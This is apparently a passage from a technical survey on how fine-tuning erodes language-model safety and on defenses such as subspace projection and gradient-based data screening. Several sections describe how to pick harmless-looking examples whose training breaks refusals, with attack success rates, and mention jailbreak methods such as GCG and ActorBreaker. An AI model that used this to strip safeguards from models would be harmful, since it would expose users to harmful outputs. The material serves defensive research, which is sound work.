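The method lets the model generate its own answer and, at each token, pulls its probabilities toward those of a frozen copy that has been instructed to be safe. Compared with SFT on self-written refusals, this improved the balance of safety and reasoning on five reasoning models, with the largest gain, 8.9 points, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

This explanation is compatible with gradient conflict, since the text a model trains on determines its safety gradient. Corrections confined to a few early tokens may conflict less with other objectives. But training on the model's own answers is not enough by itself to prevent capability loss. GRPO also trains on the model's own answers, and without a KL penalty or a projection, Niu and colleagues' models still lost much of their general ability.

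## Whether safety directions can be isolated and avoided throughout training

Projection assumes that safety occupies directions a task doesn't need, and that an update orthogonal to those directions stays harmless throughout training, not just for one step.

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested the first assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

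### Useful and harmful updates share directions

Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's, as Safe LoRA and AsFT also do. They then applied a singular value decomposition to the difference for each weight matrix, which ranks directions by how much alignment training changed the matrix along them. The top $k$ directions, the columns of $U_k$, span a candidate safety subspace, and $P_k = U_k U_k^\top$ projects onto it.

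They then fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 math problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. For each run, they took the part of the weight change $\Delta$ that lay inside the subspace, $P_k\Delta$, added only that part to the aligned model and tested the result. They used random directions as a control.

After projection, the harmful update kept no more of its squared length than the math update. For both updates, the share kept rose linearly with $k$, and random subspaces gave the same line. This suggests that harmful training did not work mainly through safety directions, since the harmful update should then have kept a larger share than the math update.

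The directions differed in their effects. The table shows results for the top quarter of directions. Each cell gives four values in order: the aligned model, the update projected onto random directions, the update projected onto the top directions, and the full update. Accuracy is the percentage correct on GSM8K after math training. Harmfulness is the average rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, after harmful training.

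| Model | Accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47 / 50 / 53 / 61 | 1.55 / 1.65 / 1.80 / 2.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 / 17 / 21 / 36 | 2.80 / 3.05 / 3.29 / 4.07 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61 / 63 / 64 / 72 | 1.47 / 1.50 / 1.71 / 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74 / 75 / 74 / 81 | 1.30 / 1.40 / 1.56 / 2.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 / 23 / 24 / 30 | 1.74 / 1.91 / 2.34 / 3.41 |

The top directions usually strengthened both kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update in these directions has a large effect, and that the directions have no special connection to safety.

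They describe the two effects as equal, but in this table the effect on harmfulness is larger. On average, the top directions produced 37% of the full rise in harmfulness and 29% of the full gain in accuracy, compared with 13% and 20% for random directions. The accuracy figures are rough because the full gain was sometimes only 7 to 11 points.

The difference shrank when the training mixture contained 20% harmful data, which is closer to what a fine-tuning provider might face. The top quarter of directions then produced 20% of the rise in harmfulness and 27% of the gain in accuracy, while random directions produced 12% and 19%.

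Ponkshe and colleagues also projected the top directions out of the mixed update, as a defense would. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. The pattern also held when they projected one layer at a time and in a 1-billion-parameter model whose safety training used DPO. In two models, general knowledge stayed steady and refusals of harmless requests stayed at 6% or less, so the projection had not broken the models or made them refuse everything.

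A second kind of subspace, built from base models trained only on safe answers, is less informative about which weight directions affect safety, because those models had learned little about refusing. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the two safety-tuned models in the results already had harmfulness ratings of 3.41 and 3.54, compared with 4.13 and 4.27 for their base models.

### Overlapping subspaces

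Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety has its own directions elsewhere in the weights by comparing the main directions of the weight updates from alignment, harmful fine-tuning and math fine-tuning. They scored overlap from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap the most if safety has a dedicated subspace, but they did not in any layer of any model tested.

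One weakness of this comparison is that the math and harmful updates could look alike because both start from the aligned model, whatever data was used. Both also come from short runs with the same settings, whereas the alignment update covers all of the developer's post-training.

In the last test, Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 math prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and compared the main directions of the resulting activations. The directions from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the math prompts.

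A model can separate the two kinds of prompt even when their overlap is high. Suppose harmful prompts produce activations $(x, 1)$ and harmless ones produce $(x, -1)$, with $x$ anywhere between −10 and 10. Both sets vary mostly along the first axis and span the same plane, so their overlap is complete, but the sign of the second coordinate distinguishes them perfectly. Cao and colleagues used a probe to find this kind of separation in all 138 of their fine-tuned models.

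Ponkshe and colleagues accept that changing activations along a single direction can switch refusals on or off in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety and that developers can protect it without harming anything else.

### Low-rank and separable

Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 20 directions carry the safety signal. This suggests that safety is low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for nearly all of the safety loss's sensitivity to the weights. Safety can be low-rank without being separable from a task, which would require that the model can learn the task without using those directions.

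When a fraction $s$ of the task gradient's squared length lies in the safety directions, projecting them out slows the first-order fall in the task loss by the same fraction $s$. Even when safety is as low-rank as possible, with only one direction, $s$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. For example, in a model with two weights and a safety gradient of (0, 1), projection leaves a task gradient of (1, 0) unchanged but reduces a task gradient of (0, −1) to zero.

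The two groups also studied different directions. Zhang and colleagues used gradients of the refusal loss, while Ponkshe and colleagues used the total weight change from alignment. The smallest subspace Ponkshe and colleagues tried had 1% of the possible directions, or about 40 for an attention matrix in Llama-2-7B. Their results are therefore more direct evidence against Safe LoRA and AsFT than against methods such as SafeGrad and SPF, which use safety gradients.

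Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) estimate the drawbacks of separation in *SafeAnchor*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medicine, then law, then code. Before each stage, they found the directions in which small weight changes most affect the model's predictions on 500 safety examples. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of this sensitivity, whereas with ordinary training data the sensitivity was spread almost evenly across directions. They then removed the safety directions from every task gradient.

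| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| No projection | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |

The safety score averages refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias. Strict projection prevented three-quarters of the fall in safety but lost 18% of the gain on the tasks. Removing eight random directions, out of 131,072 dimensions in a typical layer, would have lost almost none of that gain. In this experiment, safety was low-rank and partly separable. The few safety directions mattered a good deal for the tasks, but the model could still achieve most of the gain without them.

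The relaxed version restores some of the removed component in less sensitive layers. This should improve task performance and reduce safety somewhat, but both scores improved, and Guo and colleagues do not explain why.

Another response is to create the separation deliberately. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) treats safety and general learning as entangled in ordinary weights, and rewrites the weights to separate safety-critical components from those that can change during fine-tuning.

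### Different safety data, different regions

A defense also has to find the same safety directions whichever harmful prompts it uses. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, that particular weights, neurons or layers are responsible for a model's safe behavior. They ran four published methods for finding such regions on ten safety datasets each. For three of the methods, they measured overlap by dividing the number of components shared by all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one, so identical regions would score 1.

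| Method | Selects | Overlap | Overlap without utility components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The last column excludes components that the same method also selects on ordinary instructions. Much of the overlap between the regions was therefore not specific to safety. Li and colleagues could not identify a unique set of safety layers with the fourth method.

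The overlaps are low compared with the ideal of 1 but far above chance. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have essentially no overlap, while SNIP's selections of that size in Llama-2-7B scored 0.29. The selections share some weights, but the rest depend on the data.

The overlap depended on the source of the prompts. Nine of the ten datasets for SafeNeuron came from one collection, and adding the ninth of these lowered the overlap by only 3.3%. Adding the tenth dataset, which came from a different source, lowered it by 23.7%. A developer who checks stability by drawing repeated samples from one collection could easily overestimate how universal a region is.

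Li and colleagues also cite conflicting results on freezing these regions during fine-tuning. Two earlier teams preserved safety this way, but another found that it did not stop fine-tuning attacks. Directions made up of many weights, such as those SafeAnchor protects, might be more stable, but Li and colleagues did not test them.

### The Fisher matrix and the curvature of safety

The second assumption, that an orthogonal update stays harmless, came under attack in February 2026, when a group of researchers published a theory of how harmless fine-tuning can damage safety even if it starts at right angles to every sensitive direction. The theory measures sensitivity with the Fisher matrix. If $\ell = \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the log-probability of an answer $y$ to a safety prompt $x$, the matrix is

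$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \ell \, \nabla \ell^\top\right],$$

averaged over prompts and the model's own answers. This is the matrix $F$ from the analysis of SafeGrad's KL loss. With the KL divergence from the original model as the safety loss, a small weight change $d$ raises that loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top F d$, so the Fisher matrix is its curvature at the original weights. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is a direction in which a small movement does a lot of damage.

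Let $g$ be the task gradient at the start, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, and $P$ the projection onto the most sensitive directions. The theory's central assumption, the alignment instability condition, has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few eigenvalues of $F$ are large and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The task gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so $\|Pg\|$ is close to zero.
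3. **Curvature coupling.** The task gradient turns toward the sensitive directions as training proceeds. Formally, $\|F^{1/2}PHg\|$ is at least some positive number $\gamma$.

The vector $Hg$ describes how the task gradient changes as the weights move along it. With very small steps, and $t$ for the number of steps times the step size, the weights after a short time have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 \approx -t g + \frac{t^2}{2} Hg.$$

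The first term has no component in the sensitive directions, by the second part of the condition. The sideways drift comes from the second term and grows as $t^2$. The safety loss depends on the square of the drift, so it grows as $t^4$:

$$L_{\text{safe}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left\|\frac{t^2}{2}F^{1/2}PHg\right\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how training can increase the safety loss even when the first task gradient doesn't affect it. Let both weights start at zero, with a task loss of $-a + ab$ and a safety loss of $4b^2$. The task gradient is initially $(-1, 0)$, so at first training only raises $a$. The gradient with respect to $b$ equals $a$, so as $a$ rises, $b$ starts to fall. After a short time $t$, $a$ is about $t$, $b$ is about $-t^2/2$ and the safety loss is about $t^4$. That is about 0.0001 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.0016 at $t = 0.2$. Doubling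 the training time multiplies the safety loss by about 16, so a failure could look sudden after a period with little visible change.

### How far the proof goes

The theorem covers only a short initial period in which second-order approximations hold, and it assumes plain gradient descent with tiny steps, without sampling noise or Adam. If the initial overlap $\|Pg\|$ is small but not zero, the drift from that overlap grows in proportion to $t$ and dominates at first. The $t^4$ law can then apply only after the curvature term exceeds this drift and before the approximation fails.

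The proof also has a gap. It allows an error in the safety loss of up to a constant times $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$, so the stated bound does not guarantee any damage.

A more careful expansion partly repairs it. Suppose the task gradient initially has no first-order effect at all on the model's predictions for safety prompts. Then the leading term of the safety loss is

$$L_{\text{safe}} \approx \frac{t^4}{8}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\nabla \ell^\top Hg + g^\top (\nabla^2 \ell)\, g\right)^2\right].$$

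So $t^4$ is typically the right order. But the expression inside the square combines the turning of the task gradient, which the condition bounds from below, with the curvature of the model's predictions along $g$. These two parts can cancel, so the condition does not make damage inevitable, although its proponents say it does.

They did not test the $t^4$ law or measure the coupling $\gamma$ in their experiments, and they say computing $\gamma$ would take a prohibitive amount of compute. Testing the law would be easier. One could record the safety loss at many points early in training and check whether doubling $t$ multiplies it by 16.

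They tested only the first part of the condition and an overlap score. They estimated the Fisher matrix from only 100 safe answers. Its eigenvalues fell off sharply, but 100 gradients can give at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues whatever the data. SafeAnchor's comparison with ordinary training data is better evidence that safety is low-rank.

The overlap score is $\Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the weight change from fine-tuning and $F$ is computed before fine-tuning. Its proponents fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. It missed a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected using the examples' gradients. These raised harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.68 in one model and from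 1.11 to 3.70 in the other, but their overlap scores were similar to those of harmless data. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

The proponents suggest using the score to assess risk before training, but computing it requires the weight change, which is known only after training. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a dataset can score higher just by moving the weights further.

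### Fixed and recomputed projection

The proponents' theorem covers training that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions and then runs freely, whereas a projection defense corrects every step. The theorem therefore does not support their claim that projection protects only temporarily because curvature turns training back toward those directions. In the example above, removing the $b$ component from each gradient keeps $b$ at zero indefinitely, even if the developer identifies that direction only once.

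A fixed projection can also fail because the sensitive directions rotate during training. In a modified example, the task loss is $-a$ and the safety loss is $4(b + a^2/2)^2$. At the start, only $b$ affects safety to first order. A fixed projection holds $b$ at zero, but as $a$ rises to $t$, the sensitive direction rotates from $(0, 1)$ to $(t, 1)$ and the safety loss again reaches $t^4$.

Defenders of projection can reply that they could recompute the directions as training goes on. In the second example, the weights would then follow the curve $b = -a^2/2$, on which the safety loss is zero. With a finite number of steps, they lag slightly behind. If training takes $N$ steps and recomputes the direction every $K$ steps, the final safety loss is, for small $t$, about

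$$\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2 t^4.$$

In a 100-step run, recomputing the projection every 10 steps reduces the damage to about 1% of its level under a fixed projection. Recomputing it at every step reduces the damage to about 0.01% of that level.

This is a strong reply to the geometric argument, but it assumes that the developer can find the true sensitive directions each time. The developer estimates them from a limited set of safety prompts, and the results from Li and colleagues suggest that different prompts could give different estimates. Adam can also turn a projected gradient into a step that is no longer orthogonal to those directions.

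Recomputing the safety directions does not repair damage to safety, so a developer would still need a separate safety term like SafeGrad's. If the sensitive directions keep changing, avoiding both the old and new ones leaves fewer and fewer directions for learning the task.

### How quickly the directions move

SafeAnchor's experiments give a rough idea of how fast safety directions change during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues recomputed the directions after fine-tuning on each subject and merged them with the old ones. The average cosine between the directions before and after was 0.91 for medicine, 0.89 for law and 0.87 for code. Across all three subjects it was 0.82, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces. At a cosine of 0.82, a stored direction still covers about two-thirds of the squared length of the current one.

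Keeping the original directions throughout lowered the final safety score from 85.2 to 80.1. Refreshing helped, then, but the fixed version was still far ahead of the 43.6 for training without any protection. Each subject also took over 900 steps, during which the directions stayed fixed. After the first subject, before any refresh, the safety score had fallen by only 1.6 points. (The full method also includes a KL penalty, which would have helped.)

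This looks very different from what Sun and colleagues found. Their stored directions for general ability became useless within a run of about 78 steps, possibly because each direction was a single average gradient, which can change quickly as the model learns. The main eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix show which weight changes most affect the model's predictions, and these may change more slowly. The comparison is loose, though, because Sun and colleagues trained the model toward refusals rather than on a new subject.

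Even with refreshing, SafeAnchor kept losing about two points per subject when Guo and colleagues extended the sequence to five subjects, and it ended at 81.6. They warn that a longer sequence could use up the directions left for learning, though the number of protected directions stayed at about eight per layer over the first three subjects. Their version of SafeGrad fell to 67.4 after three subjects. This would be evidence against frequent recomputation if their version recalculated the safety gradient at every training step, as the original does, but their description could also mean once per subject.

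Directions in activation space also move during fine-tuning. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracks the angle between a model's current refusal direction and its original one at each layer, and adds a penalty to the loss to limit the drift.

### Damage outside the protected directions

Tracking the right weight directions may still not be enough if a defense covers only part of the model. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, consider one layer with weights $W_0$ and input $h_0$. If fine-tuning changes them by $\Delta W$ and $\Delta h$, the change in the layer's output, before its nonlinear function, is approximately

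$$W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0.$$

A null-space projection makes the second term zero on the chosen harmful prompts, but the first can still be nonzero because the layer may receive a different input. Peng and colleagues conclude that constraining the weights alone is not enough.

The argument is weaker than it looks for a whole network because, as with GuardSpace, exact protection of every trained matrix would keep $\Delta h$ at zero throughout. But practical protection is only approximate, and Peng and colleagues apply their projection to only one matrix in each layer, the output matrix of the feed-forward block. Small errors can then pass from layer to layer. Their method, CWAC, computes the projection once and also penalizes changes to internal features linked to refusals. They report that it had the lowest harmful scores of the methods they compared on four models.

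Guard models, which screen requests for other systems, can be used to test whether protecting a subspace protects behavior. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three such models on 2,000 Alpaca examples and tracked 32 precomputed activation directions per layer.

In Granite Guardian, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0% after fine-tuning, and the part of the activation change that lay within the 32 safety directions was, on average, 77% as long as the whole change. These results do not establish that fine-tuning specifically disrupts safety, because the 32 directions also include those in which activations vary most among harmful prompts or among harmless ones. The model had also stopped giving coherent answers, which is a broader failure than a loss of refusals.

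WildGuard failed in a different way. Its refusals fell from 35% to 5%, yet its internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. Hossain and colleagues attribute the failure to the part of the model that turns this separation into a decision. They tested refusals on only 20 prompts, so the count fell from seven to one. If the drop holds up on a larger test, even a defense that perfectly preserved the directions separating harmful from harmless prompts would not have prevented it.

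## Screening harmless-looking training data by its gradients

A developer can remove the most damaging examples before training starts instead of correcting each update. An ordinary content filter can find these examples when they are openly harmful, but it is much less useful on a dataset like Alpaca, whose examples look harmless even though training on them weakens refusals. Damaging examples can also be found using gradients, which show how training on an example would change the model, whatever the example is about.

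### From a gradient to a score

Let $z$ be a harmless example and $h$ a harmful request paired with a harmful answer, with gradients $g(z)$ and $g(h)$. By the same first-order approximation as for the safety loss, one training step on $z$ lowers the loss on $h$ by about $\eta\,\langle g(z), g(h)\rangle$. The warning sign is therefore a positive inner product with harmful data, whereas in earlier sections it was a negative inner product with refusals.

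*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) turns this approximation into a screening rule with two reference sets, called anchors.

1. Take ten harmful requests, and pair each one with a harmful answer and with a refusal.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually settle whether the model refuses.
3. Scale every gradient to length 1. Without this step, the ranking favored short answers.
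4. Average the gradients for the harmful answers to get $g_{\text{harm}}$, and those for the refusals to get $g_{\text{safe}}$.
5. Give each candidate example the score

$$\langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

The subtraction has a simple interpretation. For one harmful request, the loss on the harmful answer minus the loss on the refusal is

$$\log\frac{p(\text{refusal})}{p(\text{harmful answer})},$$

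the log odds of refusing rather than complying. The gradient of this quantity is $g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}}$. A step on $z$ therefore lowers the log odds of refusing by about $\eta$ times the score. (Scaling the gradients to length 1 makes this only approximately true.)

Ranking examples only by their similarity to harmful answers can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one example has inner products of 0.3 with the harmful anchor and 0.4 with the refusals, while another has −0.2 and −0.5. The first example scores −0.1, so it makes refusal slightly more likely relative to compliance. The second scores +0.3, so it makes compliance more likely relative to refusal, even though both answers become less likely. A developer who checked only the harmful anchor would wrongly rank the first example as more dangerous.

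### A hundred damaging examples

He et al. used the rule to pick 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly and fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on them for five passes, or 25 steps. The original model complied with none of 520 harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning, which here is the percentage of answers that GPT-3.5 rated 5 out of 5 for harmfulness, averaged over five runs.

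| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Harmful anchor only, highest 100 | 46.6 | 4.9 |
| Harmful anchor only, lowest 100 | 53.1 | 47.9 |
| Both anchors, highest 100 | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| Both anchors, lowest 100 | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| Whole dataset, one pass | 34.6 | 44.8 |

The 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave a rate of 65.8%. Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine near zero on harmless data, but that average could hide a minority of damaging examples like these.

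Ranking with only the harmful anchor failed. The lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did as much damage as the highest-ranked, and on Dolly the lowest-ranked did more. In the test by Guo and colleagues described earlier, the 100 Alpaca examples least similar to harmful data still gave an attack success rate of 52.7%. That ranking also used harmful data alone, so the test may have understated how well gradients can identify damaging examples.

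The second anchor fixed the ranking on Alpaca but only partly on Dolly, where the examples that the full rule ranked safest gave a higher rate than random ones (17.5% against 8.2%). Both Dolly figures varied a lot between runs.

The average cosines with the harmful gradient were tiny, at 0.05 for list-style examples, 0.01 for GSM8K mathematics problems and about −0.04 for random examples. By the one-anchor formula, training on random examples should have made harmful answers less likely, yet compliance rose from 0% to 13%. This can happen if training lowers the probability of refusals even faster, or if the gradients change over the 25 steps.

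He and colleagues also found that the selected examples did more damage in small batches. They suggested this was because the selection rule scores examples one at a time, which is closer to how training works with small batches. But smaller batches also mean more training steps, which could explain the result equally well. Five passes over 100 examples take 50 steps with batches of 10 and only 10 steps with batches of 50.

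### Dependence on the anchors

The rule's effect depends heavily on which harmful examples the developer chooses. When He and colleagues took the ten harmful requests from hate speech instead of illegal activities, the attack success rate for the highest-scoring examples was 40.2%. The type of refusal also affected the rate, which was 34.8% for near-identical refusals, 24.1% for varied ones and 40.2% for both kinds together. In a further test, using five harmful examples instead of ten reduced the rate from 54.8% to 17.1%.

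A score with no anchors can work about as well. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the anchor with the example itself, so the score is the squared length of the example's gradient, $\langle g(z), g(z)\rangle$. A large value marks an example as an outlier for the model. Over 90% of the examples selected this way had very short answers.

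That bias is partly mechanical. If the loss is an average over $n$ tokens whose gradients point in unrelated directions, its gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a one-token answer has a gradient ten times as long as a 100-token answer. Guan and colleagues therefore used

$$\log(\langle g(z), g(z)\rangle + 1) + \log(n + 1),$$

which favors longer answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples and had GPT-4 rate its answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly, compared with 3.52 and 3.40 for the two-anchor rule and less than 1.25 for random examples.

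The length of a gradient does not show whether it opposes refusals, so the success of this score weakens the case that the two-anchor rule works by finding gradient conflict. Both rules might instead find examples that change the model a lot, and a large enough change in almost any direction might damage refusals. Measuring the two-anchor score of Guan and colleagues' examples would help separate these explanations.

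In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected training examples by gradient length to preserve safety. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 Dolly examples, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the longest-gradient examples, 12.7% with random ones and 5.8% with those nearest the median length. In a longer series of tasks on three models, choosing the examples with the shortest gradients was even safer but lowered task performance by one or two points.

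### Filtering nearly a million examples

Gradients for a full post-training dataset long took too much compute and storage to collect. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made collecting them practical with a method called SimpleLoRIF, and applied it to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 examples for training chat models.

The method saves work in three ways. It uses a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to score data meant for other models. It computes gradients only in the last four transformer blocks, so the backward pass can stop early. And it compresses the gradient of each weight matrix to a 32 × 32 matrix, using random projections that preserve inner products on average, then approximates that matrix by the product of two vectors, $uv^\top$. This leaves 64 numbers to store in place of 1,024. The similarity of two examples is

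$$\sum_{\text{layers}} (u \cdot u')(v \cdot v'),$$

which equals the inner product of the compressed gradients. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 processors. Reddy and colleagues chose the last four blocks because they gave a good balance of speed and accuracy in a test on mathematics, where gradient similarity had to predict which questions a model would newly solve after training. They did not repeat the test for safety.

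The harmful anchor consisted of 43,469 unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF dataset, grouped into clusters so that each Tulu 3 example could be compared with the nearest cluster instead of one overall average. There was no second anchor made of refusals. SafeTulu is the dataset left after removing the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3.

They fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu and on four alternatives: all of Tulu 3, and three versions of it with 20% of the examples removed. They chose which examples to remove at random, with a content judge (Qwen3-8B, which scored each example for unsafe content), or with their own implementation of the two-anchor rule. Each cell in the table contains two attack success rates, averaged over three runs. The first is for GCG, which optimizes a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. The second is for ActorBreaker, which leads the model towards a harmful answer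 over several turns of conversation.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 / 43.0 | 38.0 / 42.7 | 48.3 / 47.0 | 11.7 / 41.7 |
| Random removal | 52.0 / 41.7 | 40.0 / 43.3 | 48.0 / 46.0 | 9.7 / 43.7 |
| Content judge | 47.3 / 39.7 | 39.0 / 41.7 | 46.3 / 45.7 | 8.7 / 43.3 |
| Two-anchor rule | 46.3 / 42.0 | 35.3 / 43.3 | 49.0 / 46.7 | 9.3 / 41.3 |
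| SafeTulu | 37.0 / 36.3 | 30.3 / 39.7 | 41.3 / 43.3 | 7.0 / 37.7 |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate in every column for both attacks. Reddy and colleagues report a relative improvement of "up to 22%" on GCG. That figure comes from Qwen, where the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%. The relative falls on Llama-3.2 and Olmo were 20% and 14%.

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the relative fall was larger, at 40%, but the absolute fall was less than five points, and removing examples at random produced a fall of two points. ActorBreaker's success rate on this model fell by four points, not much more than the variation between runs.

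Reddy and colleagues give no attack success rates from before training, so these experiments compare training sets but do not measure how much safety the models lost. Even with SafeTulu, more than a third of the ActorBreaker attacks succeeded against each model.

### What the filter cost, and what it removed

Llama-3.2, Olmo and the larger Llama scored within 2.3 points of their full-dataset results when trained on SafeTulu, across six tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, coding and medicine. One poor run with the full dataset probably explains most of Qwen's larger apparent gains, from 37.2 to 46.1 on IFEval and from 52.6 to 58.1 on GSM8K. The standard errors for training Qwen on all of Tulu 3 were 7.4 and 8.2 points on these tests, far above those for the filtered sets, and removing data at random also raised IFEval to 45.2.

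The models also did not become safer by refusing everything. On ORBench, a test of needless refusals, three models refused less often with SafeTulu than with the full dataset, while Olmo's rate was 1.6 points higher. All the rates were high, between 50% and 70%.

The filter removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the parts of Tulu 3 meant to teach safe behavior, which is twice the overall removal rate. One removed example is a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. A refusal and a harmful answer to similar requests probably have partly similar gradients because they share a subject, and a harmful anchor alone cannot subtract the shared part. The two-anchor rule can, but it did worse on all four models in this comparison. The two methods also differ in other ways, such as the clustering, so the results do not show which difference caused the worse performance.

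Removing more data did not always help. The next table gives GCG's success rate on Llama-3.2-1B.

| Share removed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient filter | 38.0 | 35.0 | 33.7 | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| Content judge | 38.0 | 36.3 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |

When the gradient filter removed 40% of the data, it no longer had any benefit. Reddy and colleagues suggest that by then it was removing data that supports safety, which is consistent with the high removal rates for the two safety subsets. The developer therefore has to choose the removal fraction by testing, and this choice implicitly sets the trade-off between safety and capability.

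The comparison with the judge is also less favorable to gradients than the 20% results suggest. At 10%, the two filters were only 1.3 points apart, which is within the noise. The judge gives whole-number scores from 0 to 5 and breaks ties at random, and Tulu 3 is mostly clean. At the 20% setting, the judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven collections, including mathematics, code and tables. Reddy and colleagues take this evenness as a sign that the judge detects only surface content, but random tie-breaking would produce the same pattern. If so, the judge flagged only about 5% of Tulu 3, and about three-quarters of what it removed was chosen at random. That would explain why its results at 20% resemble those of random removal. The gradient filter's advantage may be that it can still rank examples that a content judge does not flag.

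### Learning the ranking from a safety loss

SEAL learns a weight for every example in the customer's data. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, set this up as two nested problems:

$$\min_\omega\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*(\omega)) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; z_i).$$

The inner problem trains a model with weight $\sigma_i$ on example $z_i$. The outer problem adjusts the numbers $\omega$ that determine those weights so that the trained model has low loss on safe data. Solving this exactly would require retraining the model for every change in the weights, so SEAL instead trains two models side by side, one on the weighted data plus safe data and one on the weighted data alone. It lowers an example's rank if the first model fits that example worse than the second does.

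This comparison is closely related to gradient conflict. If the first model differs from the second by one small step on the safe data, the gap in their losses on $z$ is about

$$-\eta\,\langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}}\rangle,$$

which is positive exactly when the two gradients conflict. Over a full run, SEAL in effect accumulates this evidence from many points in training, while He and colleagues measure it only at the start. To save memory, however, most of Shen and colleagues' experiments left out the second model. SEAL then lowers the rank of any example that the first model fits badly, whether the reason is safety or just difficulty.

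SEAL worked well when some of the data were openly harmful. Shen and colleagues mixed 22,000 potentially unsafe examples into 90,000 ordinary ones and kept 80% of the total. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to harmful prompts with those of a model trained on all the data, so a win rate of 50% would mean no difference. On Llama-3-8B, the model trained on SEAL's selection won 69.3% of the time, and the one trained on a random selection won 56.3%.

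On harmless data, SEAL lost its advantage over random selection on harmful prompts. When Shen and colleagues kept 90% of an ordinary instruction dataset for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the win rate on these prompts was 52.6% with SEAL and 53.5% with random selection. SEAL was about two points ahead on general tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. It therefore seems better suited to finding openly bad examples than harmless-looking ones.

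### Using activations in place of gradients

If an example's effect on refusals is visible in a model's activations, screening does not need gradients at all. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, compute the average activation in one layer when the model reads harmful answers, subtract the average for refusals of the same requests, and call the result $v$, the compliance direction. The score of a training example is

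$$(a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{model}}) \cdot v,$$

where $a_{\text{train}}$ is the average activation over the training answer. The second term, $a_{\text{model}}$, should be the same average for the answer the model would have given itself. To avoid generating one for every example, DataShield uses the activation at the last token of the prompt.

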